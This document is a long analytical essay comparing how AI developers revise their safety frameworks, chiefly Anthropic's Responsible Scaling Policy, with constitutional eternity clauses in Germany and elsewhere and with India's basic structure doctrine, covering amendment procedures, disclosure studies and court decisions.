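# Eternity Clauses and Basic-Structure Review as Models for Protecting AI Safety Commitments

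## How AI safety frameworks are changed, and by whom

Most constitutions contain a procedure for their own amendment, and some have eternity clauses, which put certain content beyond the reach of that procedure. India's constitution has no such clause, but its Supreme Court held that Parliament cannot use its amending power to destroy the constitution's essential features, even though the text lists none. This is known as the basic structure doctrine. Eternity clauses and the doctrine both address an old worry that those who hold power under a constitution will use its amendment procedure to escape its limits. Companies that develop advanced AI models now publish safety frameworks, policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the company will then do. These frameworks raise the same worry because the companies that wrote them can also rewrite them.

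### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to publish an AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and all three work in much the same way. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and runs evaluations (tests and other evidence-gathering) to judge whether a model has reached it. If one has, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the files that make up the trained model. Some frameworks add a stop condition, a commitment not to train or deploy the model until those safeguards are in place.

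One row of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining automated filters, access controls, security measures and a programme that pays outsiders for finding ways around the filters. It reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust.

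The row contains no promise to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by describing the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following on its own.

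Thresholds change as well, and their wording can matter a good deal. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling of progress in aggregate capabilities, not researchers' productivity. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) presented the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". In July it revised the threshold again, so that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet it, even if Anthropic estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

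METR and Anthropic then disagreed over whether the company had already reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment dated 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing, as quoted in Zinner's newsletter *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic itself drafted the threshold, redrafted it twice in a little over three months, and judged whether its own models had crossed it, though nothing in this sequence suggests that it chose the July wording to avoid a finding.

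### The revision clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the latest known version, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has a single clause on policy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to be separate from its ordinary investors. Anthropic then publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

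Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic distinguishes consultation from the stronger requirement of consent. When it selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models that it publishes every three to six months, it consults the board and needs the Trust's approval. When it changes the policy itself, it needs the board's approval and only consults the Trust. The Trust gained its power to approve reviewers through a revision in April 2026, and as the amendment clause is worded, the board could remove that power through another revision.

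The clause requires no special majority, sets no waiting period between publication and effect, and exempts no subject from revision. The clause itself has no protection either, so the board could change the rules for changing the policy by the same route. The officer who proposes revisions also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only compliance with the policy's procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

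A few passages do look like limits on content, including the promise of equally robust filters. In another, about the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion list of dated safety goals, Anthropic writes that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve it. These passages constrain the company while they stand, but the board can revise them like any others. Deleting a goal also does not always weaken the company's commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company removed a goal on finding holes in its own filters because it had finished the work ahead of schedule.

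The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the arrangement rests on trust, because the company can change the contents "at any time". That is close to right, but it overlooks the deterrent of having to change a public promise openly. Anthropic has to publish the new text on its website, where employees, customers and journalists can read it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks less often, and they too keep the decision within the company. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists the versions current in September 2026 as OpenAI's second, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's leadership makes decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils in its governance provisions, but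 its later wording is "appropriate governance function", from which an outsider cannot tell who decides.

### What developers change, and what they report

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied the results of these procedures. The study covers the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions, giving twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each commitment across these pairs, for a total of 710 instances. The study counts as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

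For each commitment, Zhu looked for the counterpart in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as additions. Zhu treated a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible for it, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or the consequence of a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

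Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Including the 173 additions in the total lowers the share to 48%. The frameworks lose or loosen old commitments while gaining new ones, and counting changes cannot show whether the new commitments make up for the old.

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published none. On a strict reading, which requires naming both the commitment and the direction of change, the eight accounts failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). On a lenient reading, which requires naming only the general class of commitment, they failed to identify 118 (30%). The table gives Zhu's figures for each pair. Its weakening column covers only changes to existing commitments, including removals and relocations.

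| Revision | Material changes | Weakening | Not identified, strict | Not identified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
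| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |

Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind removed the figure of a twofold acceleration from one of its R&D thresholds and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

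Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Under the first revision, in October 2024, the company would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk" in one scenario. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account, where the company described itself as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. A developer can sincerely believe that it has kept a policy's central commitment while an outside reader thinks that commitment has changed.

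Developers sometimes also change a framework without giving it a new version number. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same label, and the new file no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

On the strict reading, the changelogs left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading (33% against 30%), so the difference comes from changelogs that name the topic of a change but not its direction. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new instruments they have built.

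The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of the author. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, further runs of Claude models checked it, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Anthropic makes those models and its policy supplies two of the twelve pairs, which is another reason to want human coders. Agreement between the final codes and two additional models on whether an account had fully announced, partly announced or omitted a change fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate also dropped from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the 75% are therefore more reliable, but both still depend on one person's codebook.

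A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would remove most of the uncertainty about what changed. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest.

### What the law requires of a revision

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Zhu's summary, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the modified text and a justification within thirty days. The Act does not define "material modification". In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to assessing their framework at least every twelve months and attaching to each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. New York's RAISE Act,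 due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's model of published frameworks and disclosure.

These are duties to publish and explain. The developer can change its framework first and justify the change afterwards, and a poor justification does not undo the change. California can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the framework has some legal force while it is in effect. The risk of penalties also gives the developer a reason to amend a commitment before breaking it.

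Zhu criticizes the two regimes already in force because a justification explains why a framework changed but doesn't list what changed. The strict rate was 60% for the five pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the three completed after, but these are too few to show much about the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would make it easy to spot when a developer weakens its framework, but would leave the developer as free to do so as before.

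Anthropic deals with statutory requirements in documents separate from its RSP. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, closely follows the wording of SB 53. Sixteen days after version 3.4 of the RSP took effect, Anthropic revised the automated-R&D threshold in the Framework to match. A change made under a clause of the voluntary policy therefore determined the wording of a document written with the statute in mind.

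### Amendment, review and invalidity

In public law, an amendment is a change made to a document under the procedure that governs it, so a revision of a safety framework is an amendment. Entrenching a provision means making it harder to change than the rest, for instance by requiring a larger majority or, at the extreme, by forbidding any change to it. The RSP entrenches nothing, since the same clause governs changes to every sentence in it.

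Review means that another body checks a decision against a standard. That body may check only procedure, such as whether the board approved the change and whether anyone consulted the Trust. Or it may check content, including whether the board had the power to make the change at all. A decision that fails review may be void, meaning that it has no legal effect and the earlier text still applies. This is much stronger than criticism or a fine, which leave the new text in force.

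Suppose Anthropic's board approves a revision that deletes the company's last commitment to delay a dangerous model. If the board has consulted the Trust, published the text on time and logged every deletion, it has complied with the policy's revision clause and the statutory duties to publish and explain. Neither the clause nor those duties give anyone the power to declare the revision invalid because of its content.

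## Germany's eternity clause and other unamendable provisions

German constitutional law has two things that Anthropic's revision clause lacks: a written list of content that no amendment may affect, and a court that can void amendments that do. The list is in Article 79(3) of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the country's constitution. Article 79(3) is the best-known eternity clause, and the Federal Constitutional Court has been deciding cases about it for more than fifty years.

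### What Article 79(3) protects

The first two paragraphs of Article 79 set out the ordinary procedure. An amendment must be a law that expressly changes the constitution's text. It needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the Länder (the federal states) sit. Article 79(3) makes an amendment "inadmissible", whatever the majority, if it affects the division of the country into Länder, their participation "in principle" in making laws, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20".

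The two federal items are narrower than they look. Germany must have Länder, but no particular Land has a right to exist, and three Länder merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952. The words "in principle" mean the Länder must keep a real part in legislation, though not every power the Bundesrat holds. A 2006 reform reduced the number of federal laws that need the Bundesrat's consent.

Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and binds every branch of government to the basic rights that follow. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The article also binds the legislature to the constitution, and the executive and courts to law and justice.

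The clause protects the "principles laid down in" these articles, so Parliament may reword the articles as long as it preserves the principles. The clause names Articles 1 and 20 but not the articles between them, which contain most of the basic rights. It protects those rights only so far as dignity or another listed principle requires. In 1993, for example, Parliament replaced an unqualified right of asylum with a heavily restricted one. The Court upheld the change in 1996 and added that Parliament could have abolished the right altogether.

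An amendment to the Basic Law is itself a federal law, so the Court can review it for "formal or substantive compatibility" with the Basic Law, although nothing in the Basic Law expressly authorises the review of amendments. The federal government, the government of any Land or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask for this review, and any person can complain to the Court that a public authority has infringed their basic rights. The Court's decisions bind every other state body.

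### What the drafters hoped for

The Parliamentary Council drafted the Basic Law in Bonn in 1948 and 1949 with the Weimar Republic in mind. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let a two-thirds majority change anything, and the leading commentators accepted that this included the form of the state. Parliament also regularly used that majority to pass laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text. The worst of these was the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Council required amendments to change the text expressly in order to prevent this practice, and it added Article 79(3) because the practice had led to dictatorship.

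A conference of experts at Herrenchiemsee in August 1948 proposed a general ban on amendments that would abolish the free and democratic basic order. The Parliamentary Council replaced this with a list of protected principles. Two items on the list protect federalism, partly because the Nazis had stripped the Länder of their powers and partly because the Western Allies insisted on a federal structure.

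The drafters hoped the clause would force anyone who overthrew the democratic order to break the law openly, unable to tell judges, officials and soldiers that Parliament had authorised it. Few of them can have expected it to stop a coup. *The Eternity Clause* (Preuss, 2019) describes this as removing "the mask of legality" from violent revolution. It cites the legal scholars Fox and Nolte, who speculated that such a clause in the Weimar constitution might have kept Hitler from power.

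That seems optimistic. When the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, Hitler was already chancellor, the police had arrested many communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. The Act even protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) as institutions. In January 1934 a Nazi Reichstag gave the government the power to make new constitutional law, and two weeks later the government abolished the Reichsrat.

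### The Constitutional Court's decisions

The Court's first major ruling on the clause, in December 1970, was about wiretapping. In 1968 Parliament had amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. A law could now provide that the target would not be told of surveillance that served to protect the democratic order or the security of the state, and that agencies appointed by the legislature, rather than the courts, would review the case. The government of Hesse and a group of jurists argued that this affected human dignity and the rule of law.

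Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment. In their view, Article 79(3) exists to prevent a majority from abolishing the substance of the constitutional order by formally legal means, or from using an amendment to legalise a totalitarian regime after the fact. They held that it still allows Parliament to modify even elementary principles within the existing system. An amendment leaves a principle unaffected, they reasoned, if Parliament generally respects the principle and departs from it only for a special situation, for reasons plainly appropriate to that situation. The judges accepted state security as such a reason, provided that the reviewers who replaced the courts were independent and as effective as a court. They also read into the amendment a duty to notify the target once notification no longer endangered the purpose of the surveillance, and struck down the part of the surveillance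 statute that ruled out such notification.

The three dissenters argued that it takes much less to affect a principle than to abolish it, and that the clause should also protect the constitution from gradual decay. They thought secret surveillance without access to a court treats a citizen as a mere object of state power. The disagreement about wiretaps reflects a deeper one about what the clause is for. Hardly any single amendment will violate a clause that guards only against dictatorship, but if the clause also guards against gradual decay, judges will have to rule on many ordinary political compromises.

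The next major case, in March 2004, concerned a 1998 amendment that allowed the police to bug homes. Under Article 13(3), the police need facts that justify suspicion of an especially serious crime and a time-limited order, normally from three judges. Other methods of investigation must also be disproportionately difficult or unproductive. The article has no exception for intimate conversations.

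This time the Court held that human dignity gives absolute protection to a core area of private life, such as a confidential talk between spouses at home, and refused to weigh that protection against the needs of law enforcement, however serious the crime. It still upheld the amendment, by six votes to two. The majority read Article 13(3) together with Article 1, so that any statute passed under it had to bar the police from listening to the core area and require them to delete anything they recorded by mistake. Much of the existing statute failed that standard, and the Court gave Parliament until mid-2005 to rewrite it.

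The two dissenting judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, objected that the majority had added limits that Parliament had not written. Judges often uphold an ordinary law by interpreting it to fit the constitution. But an amendment changes the constitution itself, so the dissenters thought the Court should have measured this one, as written, against Article 79(3). Their objection has force, because if judges can always repair an amendment by interpretation, they never have to find that one violates the clause.

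In 2009 the Court dealt with a threat the drafters had not had in mind, that a country could give up its democratic self-government by transferring powers elsewhere, without altering Articles 1 and 20. Members of the Bundestag, the Left party's parliamentary group and others challenged three German laws connected with the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. One law approved the treaty, another amended Articles 23, 45 and 93 of the Basic Law, and the third set out the rights of the Bundestag and Bundesrat in EU affairs.

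Article 23 extends the limits of Article 79(3) to Germany's participation in the EU, and Schonberger (2009) observes in *Lisbon* that the Federal Constitutional Court's argument rests essentially on the eternity clause. Under the Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), the test is whether "the inviolable core content of the constitutional identity" remains intact. European unification must leave member states enough room to shape their citizens' economic, cultural and social conditions. The complainants could raise these issues as voters because the Court treated the right to vote as covering the principles in Article 79(3). The Court added in its press release that the principle of democracy cannot be weighed against other legal interests. This is hard to reconcile with the 1970 test, which allowed departures from a principle for good enough reasons. The later decisions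 suggest that a small core allows no exceptions, but that Parliament may change much of what lies outside it.

*An Association of Sovereign States* (Bieber, 2009) notes that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court extended the constitutional limits on European integration but found that the Treaty of Lisbon did not violate them. According to the German Bundestag's *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009), the Court upheld both the law approving the treaty and the constitutional amendment. But it found that the law on parliamentary rights gave the two chambers too little say, and barred Germany from completing ratification until Parliament had corrected the law, which it did that September.

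The Court has never struck down a constitutional amendment under Article 79(3), although Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times. The reason is unclear. Ministries and parliamentary lawyers may stop bad drafts before a vote, in which case the clause works but leaves little evidence. Or the test may be so lenient that only something close to a dictatorship would fail it. The wording of the 1970 test gives some support to the second explanation, because erosion usually comes in small steps that each have a respectable reason.

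Counting voided amendments understates the clause's effect, however. In 1970 and 2004, the judges each time upheld the amendment, read it narrowly in light of the protected principles, and struck down legislation that went further. A body that reviewed AI safety frameworks this way would rarely void a revision. It would more often tell the developer that the new text permits less than the developer had thought.

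### Repealing the clause first

Like most eternity clauses, Article 79(3) does not list itself as part of what it protects. Suppose two thirds of both chambers vote to delete it, leaving Articles 1 and 20 unchanged, and the same majority abolishes elections the next day. Neither vote changes any listed content while the clause is in force.

*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (Roznai, 2017) sets out three views on whether Parliament can remove protected content by first repealing the clause that makes it unamendable. Some lawyers accept this two-step repeal because nothing in the text forbids repealing the clause, and the content can then be amended like any other text. Others would let Parliament repeal the clause and the content together, since the outcome is the same. Roznai thinks judges should read every such clause as protecting itself. He argues that Parliament may not do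 indirectly what the constitution forbids it to do directly, and he regards the two-step repeal as a "fraud upon the constitution".

His theory of where the amending power comes from supports this answer. In his view, the people who made the constitution hold the constituent power, and they delegated the lesser power of amendment to Parliament on certain terms, much as a person hands property to a trustee. A trustee cannot escape the terms of the trust by deleting them. Anyone who thinks the amending power is equal to the power that made the constitution will not accept this premise.

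Roznai also argues on practical grounds that a clause Parliament could repeal in the ordinary way would be almost meaningless. He somewhat undercuts this argument by listing what would be left: an extra procedural hurdle, a public debate about removing the protection, and a reason for politicians to hesitate. These benefits are modest but exceed what most amendment procedures offer.

Most German constitutional lawyers hold that Article 79(3) protects itself. They can argue that deleting the only protection the principles have already counts as "affecting" them. An opponent can reply that the drafters wrote a careful list of what is protected and left the clause off it. The narrow reading of 1970 makes "affecting" harder to establish, but it also aims to prevent the abolition of the constitutional order by formally legal means, which is exactly what a two-step repeal would do.

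Article 288 of Portugal's 1976 constitution made the collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 Parliament amended Article 288 itself and dropped that principle. According to Roznai, nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. Judges might have enforced the clause, but it gave no protection because nobody who could bring a case wanted to.

A drafter can close the gap by listing the eternity clause among the provisions it protects, but whether this works depends on who adopted the clause. Roznai argues that the amending power can later undo an amendment it has declared unamendable, because no body can bind itself in this way. In 1884 France passed an amendment that barred later amendments from changing the republican form of government. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing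 slavery. The states never ratified it, but on Roznai's view a later amendment could have repealed it. The same reasoning applies to the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, which the German parliament added to Article 20 in 1968. If Roznai is right, a company board that writes an eternity clause into its own safety framework can later repeal it.

### Article 146 and the route to a new constitution

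Article 146 provides a lawful way to replace the Basic Law, which ceases to apply on the day that "a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect". In 1949 this marked the Basic Law as provisional. The Land parliaments, rather than voters, had ratified it, and it covered only the western part of the country. When Germany reunified in 1990, Parliament kept the article and adapted its wording. The article sets out no procedure, so it is unclear who would call a constitutional assembly or what majority a new constitution would need.

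The usual view, which Witkowski and Serowaniec (2021) give in *Eternity Clause*, is that Article 79(3) would not limit the content of a new constitution adopted under Article 146, because an eternity clause restricts only those who amend the existing constitution. Roznai agrees, and Hein (2017), reviewing his book in *Yaniv Roznai, Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, notes that Roznai avoids the term "eternity clause" for this reason. Some German scholars are stricter. They argue that Parliament rewrote Article 146 in 1990 using its ordinary amending power, so the article cannot be used to avoid the limits on that power. In the Lisbon judgment, the Court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality would bind even the makers of a new constitution, but it held that only the people themselves could decide to make Germany part of a European federal state.

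An exit, meaning a way to replace the constitution, can also be used to disguise an amendment. In 2011 Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution through the ordinary amendment procedure, and curtailed parliament's powers in the process. Hein nevertheless thinks that constitutions with unamendable content need an exit that politicians can realistically use, such as a constitutional convention called by the same majority that an amendment requires. This would check judges who read the protected content too broadly, but it would also give a determined majority another way to attack that content.

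### Clauses that courts enforce and clauses that they do not

Unamendable provisions have become much more common. Roznai found them in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. Roznai's book covers 742 national constitutions, though Hein describes the collection as incomplete. Witkowski and Serowaniec found unamendable provisions in 59 of the 193 constitutions now in force, or 31%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Roznai includes constitutions that have since been replaced, and Witkowski and Serowaniec count other kinds of limits on amendment separately. Neither set shows how many of the clauses a court would enforce.

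Whether an unamendable clause can be enforced depends on whether a court has the power to review the content of amendments and is willing to use it. Without such a court, the clause is declaratory, meaning that it sets a limit but relies on politicians to comply. Lawyers do not always know in advance whether a clause is enforceable. Preuss reports that in the 1990s most Czech scholars probably saw their country's clause, which protects the essentials of a democratic state governed by the rule of law, as a gentle political appeal.

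The Czech Constitutional Court decided otherwise in 2009. The government had lost its majority, and the main parties passed a one-off constitutional act to shorten the parliamentary term and hold early elections, as they had done in 1998. After a complaint by Miloš Melčák, a member of parliament, the Court annulled the act and cancelled the election. The contrast with Germany is striking because the act only provided for an early election that the main parties wanted, which is very different from setting up a dictatorship. Preuss finds that the Court has not strictly followed this precedent since.

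Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal also enforces the country's eternity clause. Article 60(4) bars Congress from even considering an amendment that tends to abolish the federation, the direct, secret, universal and periodic vote, the separation of powers, or individual rights and guarantees. In 1993 the Tribunal reviewed an amendment that authorised a tax on financial transactions. It let the tax stand but struck down two exemptions the amendment had given it. The first was from the rule against collecting a new tax in the year of its enactment, which the Tribunal classed as an individual guarantee. The second was from the rule against one level of government taxing another, which it tied to the federation. A category as broad as "individual rights" can thus cover quite technical matters.

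In Turkey, Article 4 of the constitution bars amendments to the republican form of the state, its characteristics, including secularism, and a few other provisions, such as the official language. Another article allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for their form, such as whether they received the required majorities. But in 2008 the Court annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. It reasoned that an amendment forbidden by Article 4 cannot be validly proposed, and that an invalid proposal is a defect of form. This reasoning allowed the Court to review the content of amendments as well as the procedure. Most universities stopped enforcing their headscarf bans a few years later without any constitutional amendment.

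France has protected its republican form of government from amendment for most of the time since 1884, but its Constitutional Council held in 2003 that it cannot review constitutional amendments. Witkowski and Serowaniec report that French legal writers, after a 1992 debate over the Maastricht Treaty, came to accept that such a clause must in the end yield to the sovereign's decision.

The United States Constitution has a partial example in Article V, which bars any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. This gives each state a veto rather than banning the change completely. The proviso has the same gap as the German clause, since Article V does not protect the proviso itself from amendment. No court has ever had to apply it, and it is uncertain whether a court would enforce it, because four Supreme Court justices in *Coleman v.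 Miller* (1939) would have left the whole amendment process to Congress.

Ukraine's Article 157 bars amendments aimed at ending the country's independence or violating its territorial indivisibility. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, concludes from the Crimean crisis of 2014 that these principles were mostly aspirational. A stronger court would not have helped, because Russia took Crimea by force, not through Ukraine's amendment procedure.

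## India's basic structure doctrine

Indian judges enforce limits on amendment that are not written in their constitution. German judges can start from the list in Article 79(3), but Indian judges must first decide which features of the constitution are essential, and then whether an amendment destroys one. The Supreme Court reached this position after two decades of conflict with Parliament, mostly over land.

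### From land reform to *Kesavananda*

India's constitution of 1950 included a right to property among the fundamental rights in Part III, and Article 13(2) voids any law that takes away or abridges those rights. Parliament and the states wanted to break up large estates, so in 1951 Parliament used the First Amendment to create the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that courts could not strike down for violating fundamental rights. Landowners argued that an amendment is itself a "law", so Article 13(2) voided the First Amendment. The Supreme Court of India unanimously rejected this argument that year, and a majority rejected it again in a case reported in 1965. Justice Mudholkar voted for the same result in the second case but, as the Court later recalled, asked whether changing a basic feature would be an amendment at all or, in effect, "rewriting a part of the Constitution".

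In the Supreme Court of India's *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. v. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), six of eleven judges accepted the landowners' argument that an amendment was a law, so Parliament could not use one to take away or abridge any fundamental right. Because this threatened to undo years of land reform, five of the six applied the ruling only to future amendments. These five left open whether Parliament could destroy the constitution's "fundamental structure". *Golaknath* in effect treated the fundamental rights in Part III as a listed core, and a very rigid one, since it forbade even a small abridgement.

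Parliament responded in 1971 with the 24th Amendment. It rewrote Article 368, the amendment clause, to state that Parliament may use its constituent power to amend any provision "by way of addition, variation or repeal", and that Article 13 does not apply to amendments. The 25th Amendment replaced the duty to pay "compensation" for seized property with a duty to pay an "amount". It also added Article 31C, which protected laws for distributing wealth from challenges based on equality, property and certain freedoms. If such a law declared that it served this purpose, courts could not review whether it did. The 29th Amendment added two Kerala land reform laws to the Ninth Schedule. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged all three amendments.

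The Supreme Court of India decided *His Holiness Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalavaru v. State of Kerala* on 24 April 1973, with thirteen judges giving eleven separate opinions. According to the official report, all thirteen upheld the 24th Amendment and ten overruled *Golaknath*, so Parliament could again amend fundamental rights. But the Court held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament may not use an amendment to change the constitution's "basic structure or framework" so much that the constitution loses its identity. A majority upheld the first part of Article 31C and struck down the part that barred courts from checking a law's declared purpose.

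### What the majority meant by "amend"

Most of the seven judges treated the case as a question about what "amendment" meant in Article 368. The constitution uses the word in several senses, so they looked to its preamble, history and overall scheme to find the one that fitted. The governments' lawyers had conceded that Parliament could not repeal the whole constitution and substitute another, but they claimed that it could do anything short of that, even replace democracy with one-party rule. The concession hurt their case because it meant that the power to amend had some limit. Justices Hegde and Mukherjea reasoned that repeal is a matter of substance, so a Parliament that removes a basic feature has to that extent repealed the constitution.

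Chief Justice Sikri also reasoned that, if the amending power were unlimited, a party with two thirds of the seats for a few years could ban its rivals, set up a totalitarian state and then make the constitution unamendable. Justices Hegde and Mukherjea thought such fears were relevant only where the extent of a power is in doubt, as they believed it was here.

The new wording of Article 368 made no difference to these judges. Drawing on the theory of constituent power, they held that a body with limited power cannot use that power to remove its own limits. They upheld the 24th Amendment by reading "addition, variation or repeal" as subject to the existing limit. Sikri's example was that Parliament could not replace the two-thirds majority with a simple one. The limit also protects the amendment clause itself, which rules out the two-step repeal that troubles German lawyers.

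Justice Khanna gave the majority its seventh vote, but he agreed with the six dissenters that Article 368 has no implied limits. He derived the limit from the word "amendment", reasoning that an amended constitution must still be the old constitution in a changed form. In his 2013 book on the case, the lawyer T. R. Andhyarujina doubted that a majority had ever endorsed the doctrine. According to The Wire's summary, he argued that the doctrine rested on a stray sentence in Khanna's conclusions. The objection matters for the history of the case but has little effect on current law, because later benches have treated the seven-to-six ruling as binding.

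The judges in the majority also named different essential features. Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, all resting on the dignity and freedom of the individual. Shelat and Grover included the unity of the nation and the mandate to build a welfare state. Khanna gave examples of what Parliament could not do, such as replace democracy with a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy. The lists differ because the judges inferred them separately from the preamble and the constitution as a whole, and offered them as illustrations. They did not have to agree on a complete list to decide the case.

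The six dissenters held that the amending power had no such limits. They argued that the framers knew how to protect provisions, since they had required state ratification to amend some of them, but had made none unamendable. Because the text did not distinguish essential features from inessential ones, judges would have to do so, and Parliament could not know in advance which amendments were forbidden. The dissenters saw the special majority and the next election as the proper safeguards against abuse, and warned that a constitution nobody can lawfully change invites revolution.

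Sikri, Shelat and Grover denied that the idea of a basic structure was vague. Their lists of basic features overlap heavily, and few lawyers would dispute that democracy belongs on them. But most later cases have concerned finer points, where the dissenters' worry about vagueness has been harder to answer.

### The Emergency and the 42nd Amendment

The next day, according to Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti*, the government appointed A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges who had all ruled against it.

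In June 1975 a high court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament for electoral malpractice. Her government declared a state of emergency, and in August Parliament passed the 39th Amendment. One clause exempted the past elections of the prime minister and the speaker from election law and declared the high court's order void. Four of the five judges who heard *Indira Gandhi v. Raj Narain* had dissented in *Kesavananda*, but the Court applied the doctrine and struck out the clause. *Constitutional Amendments Struck Down By Supreme Court* (Kini, 2021) reports that the Court held that special rules for these two office-holders destroyed the basic structure. The judges relied on different features, including free and fair elections, equality and the rule of law. Gandhi kept her seat because Parliament had also changed the election statute retroactively and the Court upheld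 those changes. Days later Chief Justice Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider *Kesavananda*, but he dissolved the bench after two days of argument.

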